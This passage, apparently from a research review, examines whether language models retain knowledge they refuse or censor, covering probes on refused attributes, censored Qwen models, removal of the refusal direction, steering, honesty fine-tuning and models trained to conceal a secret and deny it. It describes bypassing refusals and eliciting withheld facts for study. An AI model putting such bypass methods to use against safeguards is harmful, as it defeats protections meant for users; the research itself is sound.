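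| Political figures | Percentage of statements that are lies | 97.2 | 99.8 | 46.8 |
| Invented names | Age | 88.3 | 100.0 | 83.8 |

Some of these refusals do not hide an answer. An invented person has no age, so a model is right to decline to give one. The smaller Gemma model refused every question about yearly income, which governments publish, probably because of uncertainty about the figures rather than potential harm. Shrivastava and Holtzman deliberately included questions that models refuse out of uncertainty.

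Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals also seem to differ inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared them in six models, using 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, the hidden states for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than those for the matching control prompts were.

The table also shows that the larger Gemma model answered every question about yearly income and roughly 90% of those about the percentage of women. A probe that predicts those figures is recovering information the model gives when asked, so its success doesn't show that it can recover refused answers.

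### Correlations by entity type and model

To obtain labels, Shrivastava and Holtzman got past the refusals with two different prompts, A and B, and took the number from each reply. They dropped any entity for which the model still gave no number. Prompt A always worked, while prompt B worked on about 81% of the refused questions, but very unevenly. When they asked gemma-2-2b-it what percentage of each country's people are fat, it refused every time, and prompt B got a figure for only about one country, which is too few to train a probe.

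Shrivastava and Holtzman took the hidden states from the neutral sentence "This document describes" followed by the entity. They used a sentence instead of the bare name because the first token of any input has unusual hidden states that could distort the probe. For each attribute, they reported the correlation at the best layer. Most of the values for single attributes appear only in charts, but the paper's text gives the following ranges.

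| Entity type | Entities | Correlation between prediction and refused answer |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 222 | Best on average; above 0.8 for average IQ across models |
| Occupations | 939 | Around 0.7 for most attributes in gemma-2-9b-it, with some above 0.9; often around 0.6 in the other two models |
| Political figures | 2,282 | Much weaker |
| Invented names | 1,000 | Much weaker |

Predictions were also generally better for answers obtained with prompt A than with prompt B.

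A probe with a correlation of $r$ has a typical error $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of guessing the average every time. If a model's IQ figures for countries typically differ from their average by 10 points, a probe with a correlation of 0.8 is typically off by 6 points, and one with a correlation of 0.6 by 8. So even the good probes recover only a rough estimate of the refused figure.

Reporting only the best layer makes the results look somewhat better than they are. Suppose that Shrivastava and Holtzman held out 44 of the countries and that the hidden states contained no useful information. The correlation at any one layer would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{43} \approx 0.15$. The larger Gemma model has 42 layers, and the highest of 42 independent draws would average about 0.33. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is probably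 smaller. Picking the best layer can make a useless probe look weakly predictive, but it can't produce a correlation of 0.8.

Political figures were the largest group, so a lack of examples can't explain the weak results for them. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models' answers may vary too much, or that the models may have no linear representation of these attributes. Unstable answers would limit how well any probe could perform. If only half of the variance in the answers reflects something stable about each politician and the rest depends on the wording of the prompt, then a probe that predicted the stable half perfectly would still reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

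The invented names work as a rough control. An invented person has no true deadlift figure, so a high correlation would have meant that probes can predict figures the model made up. The weak results are only partly reassuring, because an invented name suggests little beyond sex and origin. "Surgeons" or "Norway" is associated with many facts that a model could use to make up a figure systematically, and a probe might then predict that figure well.

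### Hidden states from the bypassing prompts

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on hidden states from the bypassing prompts. These probes should do only a little better than those trained on the neutral sentence if the figure is already present when the model reads that sentence, but much better if the prompt causes the model to construct a figure.

With prompt A, correlations rose by more than 0.1 for nearly every attribute in every model. With prompt B, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. Shrivastava and Holtzman say in their results section that the models may be making up figures in response to the particular prompt, but in their discussion they call the improvement slight and take it as a sign that the models are not making figures up.

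A rise of 0.1 is substantial, since going from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the share of variance explained from 49% to 64%. The rise of 0.9 came from gemma-2-2b-it's figures for the average weight of people in each occupation. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the correlation with the neutral sentence must have been at most 0.1. Almost nothing in the neutral hidden states predicted the answer, and the prompt seems to have produced it.

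Smaller gains have a more ordinary explanation. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, probed for public facts such as the area of a state, which there is no reason for models to refuse. They compared hidden states from a bare name ("Texas") with those from a question about the attribute. The question raised the average correlation with the true values from 0.74 to 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.73 to 0.77 in Qwen2.5-32B. Asking for a fact seems to make it easier for a probe to read, even when the model had already learned it. A moderate gain is therefore compatible with both of Shrivastava and Holtzman's interpretations.

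Takagi and colleagues also found that unrelated numbers in a prompt pull a model's numerical answers towards them, especially in smaller models. The figures used as labels may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the entity. Comparing the answers from prompts A and B for the same entities would help show how much the prompt matters. If a model has a settled figure for accountants, it should give roughly that figure under both prompts.

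### Answer probes trained on base models

A base model doesn't refuse, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could ask it the same questions directly. They trained probes on the base model's hidden states and answers, then applied these probes to the chat model's hidden states for the neutral sentence. They compared the probes' predictions with the answers the chat model had given once its refusals were bypassed.

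For many attributes, the base-model probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. Transfer again worked best for countries and was often much worse for political figures and invented names, though the original probes had also predicted many of these attributes poorly. Transfer was also more reliable for answers obtained with prompt A.

The chat model's figures match a probe trained on the base model's answers, which were given without any bypassing prompt. This is better evidence than the original correlations that the bypassing prompts don't create the figures from nothing, because figures made up to suit the prompt would be unlikely to match such a probe. The match presumably comes from pretraining. But the models need not have stored a figure for each country or occupation, because two models with the same pretraining could also make up figures from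 the same associations.

The result is weaker evidence for the claim that training leaves the representations unaltered. The correlation between predictions $\hat{y}$ and answers $y$ is

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}\, \sigma_y}$$

and it doesn't change if someone multiplies all the predictions by a positive number or adds a constant to them. If every figure from the chat model were four times what the probe predicted, the correlation would still be 1. The hidden states can also move without much effect on a probe, as they did in Tsatsos's experiments with harmfulness probes.

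How far the states move may depend on how long training lasts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which trains models on an artificial grammar after deleting some of its rules, distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in hidden representations. If refusal training works similarly, longer training could weaken the transfer that Shrivastava and Holtzman found.

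### Rankings from pairwise comparisons

A model might contain information about these attributes without ever using it, but Shrivastava and Holtzman say in their abstract that the information is "actively used" by the models. Their evidence comes from a different kind of question, which asks the model to compare two entities, such as which of two countries has more income inequality or which of two occupations has the higher average IQ.

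For each attribute they sampled 15,000 pairs. This gives about 135 comparisons per country and 32 per occupation, but only 13 per political figure, so the rankings of politicians are bound to be noisier. To turn the model's choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity $i$ a score $\beta_i$ and assumes that the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

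If surgeons have a score of 1.2 for average IQ and accountants have 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the probability that the model chooses surgeons is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. An entity gets a high score if the model often chooses it, particularly over other high-scoring entities. This method can rank two occupations even if the model never compared them directly.

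Shrivastava and Holtzman then computed the Spearman correlation between the Bradley–Terry scores and the predictions of the probes trained on direct answers. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two lists order the entities. For gemma-2-9b-it, it exceeded 0.7 for the average IQ of occupations and for their percentage of women. On average, it was higher for countries than for occupations. These figures also come from the best layer.

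The two occupation results are less impressive than they first appear. The larger Gemma model refused only 10% of the questions about the percentage of women, so that ranking mostly involves information the model gives when asked. The IQ result does concern an attribute that the model usually refuses to answer questions about.

The comparisons also required getting past refusals, so Shrivastava and Holtzman adapted prompt A. Prompt B failed to produce comparisons, and prompt A failed for invented names, so they left those names out. To save computing time, they didn't run the comparisons without a bypassing prompt, so we don't know how often the models would have refused.

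The test compares two sets of answers that a model gave after its refusals were bypassed. If the model says that 90% of nurses and 15% of engineers are women, it should also choose nurses when asked which occupation has more women. A probe trained to predict the percentages will then predict the choices too. This shows that the model is fairly consistent, since answers made up at random for each prompt would not agree. But it doesn't show that refused information affects the model's behavior when nobody bypasses its refusals.

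Shrivastava and Holtzman give a hypothetical example of such an effect. A user mentions their occupation and asks what to study, and the model recommends a less demanding subject because it associates that occupation with a low IQ. That would be a much better test, because the model wouldn't refuse the question and the question never mentions IQ. They leave such tasks to future work.

### Interventions along a probe's direction

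Even a consistent ranking can't establish that the model uses the particular direction that the probe found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this for another number, the birth year of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. They trained regression probes on the hidden state at the end of each name. Then they took a probe's direction $v$, scaled to length one, and replaced one person's component along it with another person's:

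$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\, v$$

If the model uses this direction, its prediction for a base person born in the 1920s should move towards the 1980s when the source person was born in the 1980s. Emneby and colleagues compared an ordinary regression with a ridge regression, whose penalty they chose for its effect in this test. They also searched for the most effective direction without regard to decoding.

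| Direction from | Decoding error (squared, standardised years) | Error after replacement (squared decades) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Search for the strongest effect | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The ordinary regression decoded birth year best but was useless for changing the model's prediction. Its error of 13.7, equivalent to being off by about 3.7 decades, was the same as with no intervention. The other two directions reduced this to about 2.7 and 2.5 decades. Emneby and colleagues measured decoding on the same data they used to fit the probes, so some of the ordinary regression's decoding advantage is overfitting. They found the same pattern in a small artificial model where they could use every possible input, so overfitting to a sample can't be the only cause.

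The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. Split the hidden states into uncorrelated directions, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance along one of them and $c$ its covariance with the number to predict. With $n$ examples and penalty $\lambda$, the probe's weight on that direction is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction gets 20 times the weight of the other even though it has little to do with the target. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

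Shrivastava and Holtzman used ridge regression, which avoids the worst of this problem. But they chose the penalty that predicted best, which may not be the one that finds a direction the model uses. They say they weren't testing whether changing these representations would change the model's behaviour. To support the claim that the model uses the probe's direction, one could move an occupation's hidden state along it and check whether the model's comparisons change accordingly, with a random direction as the control.

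In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that audits relying on probes alone can overestimate how much control the recovered information has over behaviour. They gave models harmless questions with two options and instructed them to withhold the right one. A linear probe recovered the right option from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states every time, although the model never stated it. Only interventions on the hidden states could show how the withheld answer affected the output. The questions are easier than Shrivastava and Holtzman's in one respect, because the prompt contains both possible answers.

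### Public attributes that predict the refused one

The probes behind all of these correlations could be detecting a different attribute, just as a probe for substance abuse figures might be detecting pay. Suppose that a model's refused IQ figures for countries correlate 0.85 with national income. A probe that detects only national income would then also score 0.85. It would probably transfer from the base model as well, since both models encode roughly how rich each country is, and its predictions would agree with the model's comparisons. Shrivastava and Holtzman report no control for such attributes in the text or the appendices.

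Takagi and colleagues demonstrated the danger by training probes on one numerical attribute of people or places and testing them on others. In one comparison, a probe trained on the year people began working predicted their birth year better than a probe trained on birth year did. The two years had a correlation of 0.98 in a larger sample. Area and population also interfered with each other, though their correlation was only 0.57.

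To separate such attributes, Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation. Let $\hat{y}$ be the probe's predictions, $y$ the values it should predict and $z$ the other attribute:

$$r(\hat{y}, y \mid z) = \frac{r(\hat{y}, y) - r(\hat{y}, z)\, r(y, z)}{\sqrt{\big(1 - r(\hat{y}, z)^2\big)\big(1 - r(y, z)^2\big)}}$$

A probe whose predictions are income plus some noise might correlate 0.98 with income. If income correlates 0.85 with the refused answer, the probe will correlate about $0.98 \times 0.85 = 0.833$ with the answer, and its partial correlation with the answer, controlling for income, will be zero. A different probe might correlate 0.90 with the answer and 0.80 with income. Its partial correlation would be $0.22/0.316 \approx 0.70$, so its predictions must contain information about the answer besides income.

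In Llama 3.1 8B, the population probe's partial correlation with population stayed above 0.7 after Takagi and colleagues controlled for area. The area probe's partial correlation with area was below 0.6 after they controlled for population, and its partial correlation with population was above 0.4 after they controlled for area. Probes that score high on their intended attributes can therefore differ greatly in how much they also track other attributes.

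Shrivastava and Holtzman already have the data for a first check. The larger Gemma model answered every question about yearly income, so they could use its income figures as $z$ and measure how well the occupational IQ probe predicts after controlling for income. They could also test an income probe on the IQ answers. If the income probe predicted those answers about as well as the IQ probe does, there would be little reason to think either probe had found a representation of IQ. Checking against income alone wouldn't be enough, because occupations also differ in education, prestige and physical risk. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only one competing attribute at a time.

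The list of occupations allows another shortcut because it contains many similar titles, such as several kinds of engineer. If some are in the training set and others are held out, a probe can do well by predicting similar figures for similar titles. Holding out whole families of occupations would make this harder. A baseline trained only on the occupation names would show how much the model's hidden states contribute. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that research on whether a model's answers are correct rarely includes controls that separate a signal in the hidden state from what the prompt alone predicts.

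If a probe relies on income to predict the model's answers, the model may rely on income too. When a prompt gets past its refusal, the model has to produce some number for the average IQ of accountants, and it may work one out from income and education. It would then have had no figure for IQ before the question. This possibility makes a neutral probe's success weaker evidence that the model already had the answer. If the model does work this way, refusal training couldn't remove the answer without removing the public facts behind it, which nobody wants a model to lose.

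That possibility makes numbers a poor guide to other refused requests. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that they tested only numerical attributes, not other requests such as those to carry out a harmful task. A model can estimate an occupation's divorce rate from general impressions, and the estimate is hard to call wrong, but it can't work out a long technical procedure that way. Most of their attributes also have no agreed true value, so a probe can match the model's answer perfectly without showing that the model has any knowledge. Testing refused facts that researchers can check against independent records would avoid this problem.

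## Censored Chinese models and facts that can be checked

Researchers can check the answers that censored Chinese models withhold about Chinese politics. Chinese developers train openly downloadable models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 to avoid topics like the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. When asked about these topics, the models often decline to answer, change the subject or give a false account. Newspapers and encyclopedias record the true account, so a grader can mark each statement right or wrong.

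These facts are censored but not dangerous, since nobody can hurt anyone by learning when a dissident went to prison. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which also studied Chinese models, used political topics because researchers can study refusal with them without the severe risks of subjects such as violence.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compares ways of getting true answers from two such models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and tests whether false replies can be detected from the models' hidden states. Both parts use the same questions, so we can see how much the hidden states add to what we can learn from the models' answers.

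### 90 questions and 1,500 facts

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting how many came from each topic. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

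A question that the model always refuses scores 50 on average, while one that it mostly answers falsely scores lower, so this procedure favours questions that draw falsehoods over those that draw refusals. In the test, Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time and the smaller model 17.6%. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions that sometimes get a true answer and sometimes a false one. They expected that removing the refusal direction would lift most of the censorship on questions that a model always refuses, and would easily beat every other method there. The results are therefore better evidence about questions on which a model sometimes stated the facts unaided than about questions that it always refuses.

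To get the true answers, they had GPT-4.1-mini, which discusses these topics freely, reply to each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the replies into single claims. A claim counted as a fact if it appeared in at least three replies and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. More than 1,500 facts passed, about 17 per question. For the question of when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China and where he settled, the facts include that he left in 1996 and went to the United States. The check shows only that two language models agreed, so an error common to both would pass. But the facts are public, so anyone can look them up.

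Each censored model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash classified each reply by whether it mentioned, contradicted or left out each fact. A fact counted as revealed if more of the ten replies mentioned it than contradicted it.

### Facts revealed after unrelated training

Some methods for getting true answers change the prompt or the way the model generates its reply, others change its hidden states, and the rest change its weights. The table gives the percentage of facts revealed over ten replies.

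| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 26.5 |
| Best method using prompts or sampling | 85.9 | 60.9 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 39.5 |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | 85.7 | 42.5 |
| Further training on honesty | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 97.8 |

A single ordinary reply from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts, and asking ten times would get more than two thirds of them, so little was left to uncover. The smaller model is a better test of hidden knowledge. Honesty training raised the share of facts it revealed from 26.5% to 73.2% and lowered the share its replies mostly contradicted from 43.8% to 20.2%.

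The training data contained conversations on other subjects, such as a student who wants to pass an English exam without learning English. The assistant had received either ordinary or deceptive instructions, and the user asks it whether its last reply was honest. The assistant then assesses the reply. Such conversations can't teach a model what year Li Hongzhi left China. The smaller model also wasn't copying answers from an uncensored Western model, because Qwen3-32B, itself a censored model, wrote the assistant's side of the conversations. The smaller model must therefore have learned anything it knew about the censored topics before this training.

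The training may not need to be about honesty. Casademunt and colleagues also trained the models on Alpaca, the ordinary instructions used as harmless prompts in the harmfulness probe studies, and the replies became more truthful. The gain disappeared when they used Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. Ordinary training may weaken censorship, or the original answers may push a model towards Western views. Neither explanation requires the training to add facts about China.

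Casademunt and colleagues used prompt-based methods to get three larger models to reveal more facts without changing the weights. The share of facts revealed rose from 26% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. The prompts didn't supply the facts.

### Guesses that count as facts

A model can also mention a fact that it never learned. One question is about how the authorities treated the relatives of Liu Xiaobo, a jailed dissident, after he won the Nobel Peace Prize. Once a model will criticise the Chinese government, it can guess surveillance, harassment and house arrest from the question alone.

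The sample replies that Casademunt and colleagues published suggest that this happens. In one, Qwen3-32B claimed that Liu had won the literature prize after his death and that his wife was called Zhang Lili. Liu was alive and in prison when he won, and his wife is Liu Xia. The grader credited the reply with 11 facts and counted only one contradiction, but gave it an overall honesty score of 15 out of 100. Other replies gave his wife other wrong names and still got credit for about ten facts each.

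Suppose that a willing but ignorant model could guess a share $g$ of the facts. If it knows a share $k$ and guesses at the rest, the share it reveals is

$$r = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{r-g}{1-g}$$

With $r = 0.73$ and $g = 0.4$, the model would know 55% of the facts. This value of $g$ is made up, and nobody has measured it. One could measure it by asking the model about political events that took place after its training data ended, because any correct statement about them would have to be a guess.

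Guessing can't explain the main result, because many of the facts are names and dates, and the best prompt-based methods brought DeepSeek-R1 close to the score of GPT-4.1-mini, the model that supplied the facts. But the 73% figure probably overstates how much the smaller Qwen model knew.

### Truthfulness probes against the model's own judgment

Casademunt and colleagues then tried to distinguish truthful from untruthful replies that the two Qwen models had given without any intervention. They trained a linear probe on 306 pairs. Each pair contains the same true statement twice, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. In one copy the user has told the model to give accurate information, and in the other to give inaccurate information. The probe learns to distinguish the hidden states of the two copies.

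Because the statement is identical in both copies, the probe can't tell them apart by wording. But the training data also contains no false statements to compare with true ones. The probe learns how an instruction to deceive changes a statement's hidden states, so it can recognise a censored reply only if censorship changes hidden states in a similar way.

The comparison method needs no access to hidden states. The researchers showed the model its own reply as though another model had written it, and asked whether the reply was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. The table gives the percentage of replies that each method flagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful replies flagged and the share of truthful replies not flagged, so random guessing scores 50%.

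| Model | Method | Untruthful replies flagged | Truthful replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Asking the model | 80.9 | 8.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 85.7 | 43.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Asking GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8 | 6.1 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Asking the model | 95.5 | 29.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Probe | 68.7 | 3.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Asking GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 6.5 | 96.3 |

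On Qwen3-32B, asking the model worked much better than using the probe. The probe flagged 43% of the truthful replies about censored topics as deceptive, even though Casademunt and colleagues had set its threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary Alpaca conversations. This suggests that the probe responds partly to the topic or the tone.

On the smaller model the two methods tie, but on very little data. The percentages for its truthful replies in this table are all multiples of 1/31, so there were apparently only 31 such replies, and the probe flagged one of them. Another reason for caution is that both probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on the ten tuning questions, barely above guessing, even though Casademunt and colleagues had chosen the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on those questions. With so few questions, the low AUC may be bad luck.

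Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. The style of the replies could also explain this success. Many untruthful replies praise the government in stock official phrases, and a model instructed to mislead may represent its own words in a similar way to propaganda. A classifier trained only on the text of the replies would show how much of the probes' success style could explain, but the paper doesn't include one.

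The same problem affects the model's own judgments. A reply counted as untruthful if it had a low honesty score and mentioned at most half of the facts, whether or not it contradicted any. A model can classify such a reply as evasive even if the omitted facts aren't stored in the model. Casademunt and colleagues also dropped the replies on which their measures disagreed, which makes the task easier for every method. They got similar results with other definitions, though.

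The probes added little evidence that the models know the facts, because the models' own words had already established that in far more detail. A probe only scores a reply, so it might indicate that a statement about Li Hongzhi is false, but it can't supply a detail such as the year 1996.

Besides needing little compute, probes have the advantage of not depending on how someone words a question to the model. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, it answered yes for 20.5% of its untruthful replies and 51.6% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy was 34.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, although the same model did well when its reply was presented as someone else's. A weak probe may still be useful if a model misreports the accuracy of its own replies.

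Researchers could also probe for the withheld fact itself. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a technique from criminal investigation, where an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses its internal states to detect which one it represents as correct. Balanced accuracy across eight models was between 0.70 and 0.87. On questions whose answers the models had not learned, it was between 0.28 and 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

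The unknown questions show what result the method gives when a model lacks the knowledge, a control that the truthfulness probes don't have. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and dropped to the level of the unknown questions after unlearning. For the question about Li Hongzhi, the candidates could be 1996 and three other years. This would be a much more specific test than a truthfulness probe, but it works only if the researcher already knows the right answer.

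### Steering and sparse autoencoders on censored questions

The steering result in the table of methods comes from the same kind of training pairs as the probes. Casademunt and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states of the accurate and inaccurate copies and added it to the model's hidden states while it replied. This raised the share of facts revealed from 68.8% to 84.9% in Qwen3-32B and from 26.5% to 39.5% in the smaller model. Telling the models to be truthful raised it only to 76.1% and 26.9%.

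This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy, because changing the hidden states changed what the models revealed. Adding random noise had very little effect on the tuning questions, so a general disturbance probably isn't the cause. A random vector of the same length, added at every token, would be a closer control. The researchers' vector may also work by making the model more willing to talk, regardless of whether particular facts are true. In either case, the evidence that the model knew a fact is still that the fact appears in its reply.

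A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Yeo and colleagues used to separate harm from refusal, might show the content of a hidden fact before the model states it. Casademunt and colleagues trained one with about 65,000 features on the model's middle layer, using 500 million tokens of web text and chat. They added no text about censored topics, and they left out passages with related keywords when they generated descriptions of the features. Without these precautions, the autoencoder might have only been a way to search its own training text.

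They ranked the features by

$$\text{score}(f) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big(a_f(i)-\mu_f\big)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $a_f(i)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at token $i$, $S$ is the set of tokens they examined, $\mu_f$ is the feature's average activation on general text and $d_f$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. The logarithm favours rare features. A feature active on one token in a thousand gets a factor of 6.9, while one active on half of all tokens gets 0.7.

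Nearly all the features reflected only the words of the text where they were active, though a few suggested information beyond those words. For a question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests, one active feature concerned handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do. But protesters of all kinds hand out leaflets, so this feature may just reflect the word "protests" in the question. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that the method brings out hidden facts and left it out of their main results, but they did not rule out that it could work on other models.

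### Models trained to hide a known secret

Sparse autoencoders did much better in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to use a secret but deny having it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever using it. Another gave advice that suited only a woman or only a man but denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but refused to reveal its meaning.

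A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It received one prompt and reply, alone or with the output of a lens or a sparse autoencoder. Ordinary prompts let the audited model use its secret, while direct prompts pressed it to reveal the secret. The table shows the auditor's success in percent, except for the encoded instruction, where it shows a similarity score for the best of five guesses.

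| Secret | Prompts | Reply alone | With logit lens | With autoencoder descriptions | Best behavioural method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1 | 84.0 | 62.4 | |
| Word | Direct | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | 68.2 | 85.4 | |
| Gender | Direct | 50.5 | 66.2 | 87.0 | 97.7 |
| Instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 18.5 | 19.9 | |
| Instruction | Direct | 13.4 | 21.4 | 26.3 | 96.8 |

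The internal methods clearly found the secret word and the gender on ordinary prompts. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original chat models, before the training that gave them secrets. Using the lens on these models, the auditor guessed the word 19% of the time, which is worse than with the reply alone. It did no better than chance on gender. The useful signal therefore came from the secret, since a lens that only reflected the text would have helped equally with both models. For the encoded instruction, the best internal method compared hidden states directly with the vectors for individual words. It scored 48.8 on ordinary prompts and 52.2 on direct ones.

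On direct prompts, though, the lens found almost nothing about the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a prompt without using its secret, so the secret is often absent from the hidden states. The word was still in the weights, since the same model gave good hints about it on other prompts, but the model didn't compute it while refusing. The gender model's secret, however, was about as easy to read during refusals as at other times.

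Behavioural methods did best on direct prompts in all three cases. They reached over 95% for gender and the encoded instruction, but only 7% for the word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the 7% to training that strongly suppressed the word itself. Other prompts recovered it more often.

An implanted secret can also be unrealistically easy to read from a model's internals. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a forerunner of this study, found that the hidden word often ranked high at layer 32, and that a single autoencoder feature for "smile" was active on many tokens of a reply that never used the word. In an early draft of the later study, the training data for the word and gender models contained little besides the secret. Cywiński and colleagues noticed that this biased the hidden states towards the secret and made internal methods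 look far too effective on the word model, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat and repeated the experiment.

The censored Qwen models had no such training, which may be one reason the autoencoder failed on them. The task was also harder. The gender model has one secret with two possible values, and the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. The answer to a question about Liu Xiaobo involves a dozen or more separate facts, and a feature for "house arrest" would be hard to pick out from the other features that a political question activates.

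### From political facts to dangerous knowledge

Political refusals may work partly through the same mechanism as refusals to help with crime. Others had found the refusal direction in the Qwen models by comparing ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and the models revealed more political facts after it was removed. However, whoever removed the direction also trained the models a little afterwards to repair any damage, and this training may also have contributed to the change. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that researchers still lack systematic ways to tell censorship apart from refusals meant to protect users.

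The bigger difference is in the knowledge itself. Books, newspapers and websites repeat the main facts about Tiananmen Square, so a model has many chances to learn them. Detailed instructions for something dangerous are rarer, and developers can try to keep them out of the training data. If a model kept many short public facts, that is only weak evidence that it kept a complete dangerous procedure.

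Chinese models also don't all behave like Qwen3. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how Chinese and American models respond to political and other requests. The Chinese models had a larger extra tendency to refuse political requests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their refusals did depend on the domestic political context. Casademunt and colleagues dropped one candidate model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, because it gave false answers much less often than R1 did.

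A comparable benchmark for dangerous requests would be hard to build, because researchers would need a list of correct hazardous facts and the model would have to write them out for grading. Probes are therefore most attractive for hazardous knowledge, where their results are also hardest to check. On political facts, where researchers could check the results, the probes revealed less than the models' own replies.

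## Models that refuse alike but were trained differently

In *DANGERLENS* (October 2026), Yang and colleagues look for harmful content behind refusals of dangerous requests, without a list of correct answers to check a reading against. They compare two copies of the same model that refuse equally often but were trained differently.

The experiment used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and 1,000 dangerous requests, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. One copy of each model (the direct copy) was trained only on the safe replies, while another (the exposed copy) was trained on the harmful replies first and then on the safe ones. At each size, both copies then complied with an average of fewer than two of the 320 requests in HarmBench over three training runs.

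Suppose the exposed copy refuses to help steal passwords while its hidden states favour "phishing", among other words. A researcher with only that copy could not tell whether the word came from the harmful training, from pretraining or from the request itself, or whether the lens turns up such words for almost any request about crime. The direct copy has the same pretraining and receives the same request, so it should show the word about as often unless the harmful training is the cause. A difference between the copies therefore points to the difference in training.

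The exposed copy also had far more training overall. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, but updated the weights after every 4 examples in the harmful training and every 64 in the safety training, which makes 250 updates on harmful replies and about 16 on safe ones. A third copy that first trained on 1,000 harmless replies would show how much of the difference comes from the extra training alone, but the study doesn't include one. It would also be surprising if the earlier training left no trace after so little safety training.

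### The Jacobian lens

Yang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the tuned lens, it isn't trained to match the model's final prediction.

The lens starts from the effect of a small change. If a researcher nudges the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden states of that token and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects: each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit change in one number of the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many tokens and 1,000 ordinary texts:

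$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

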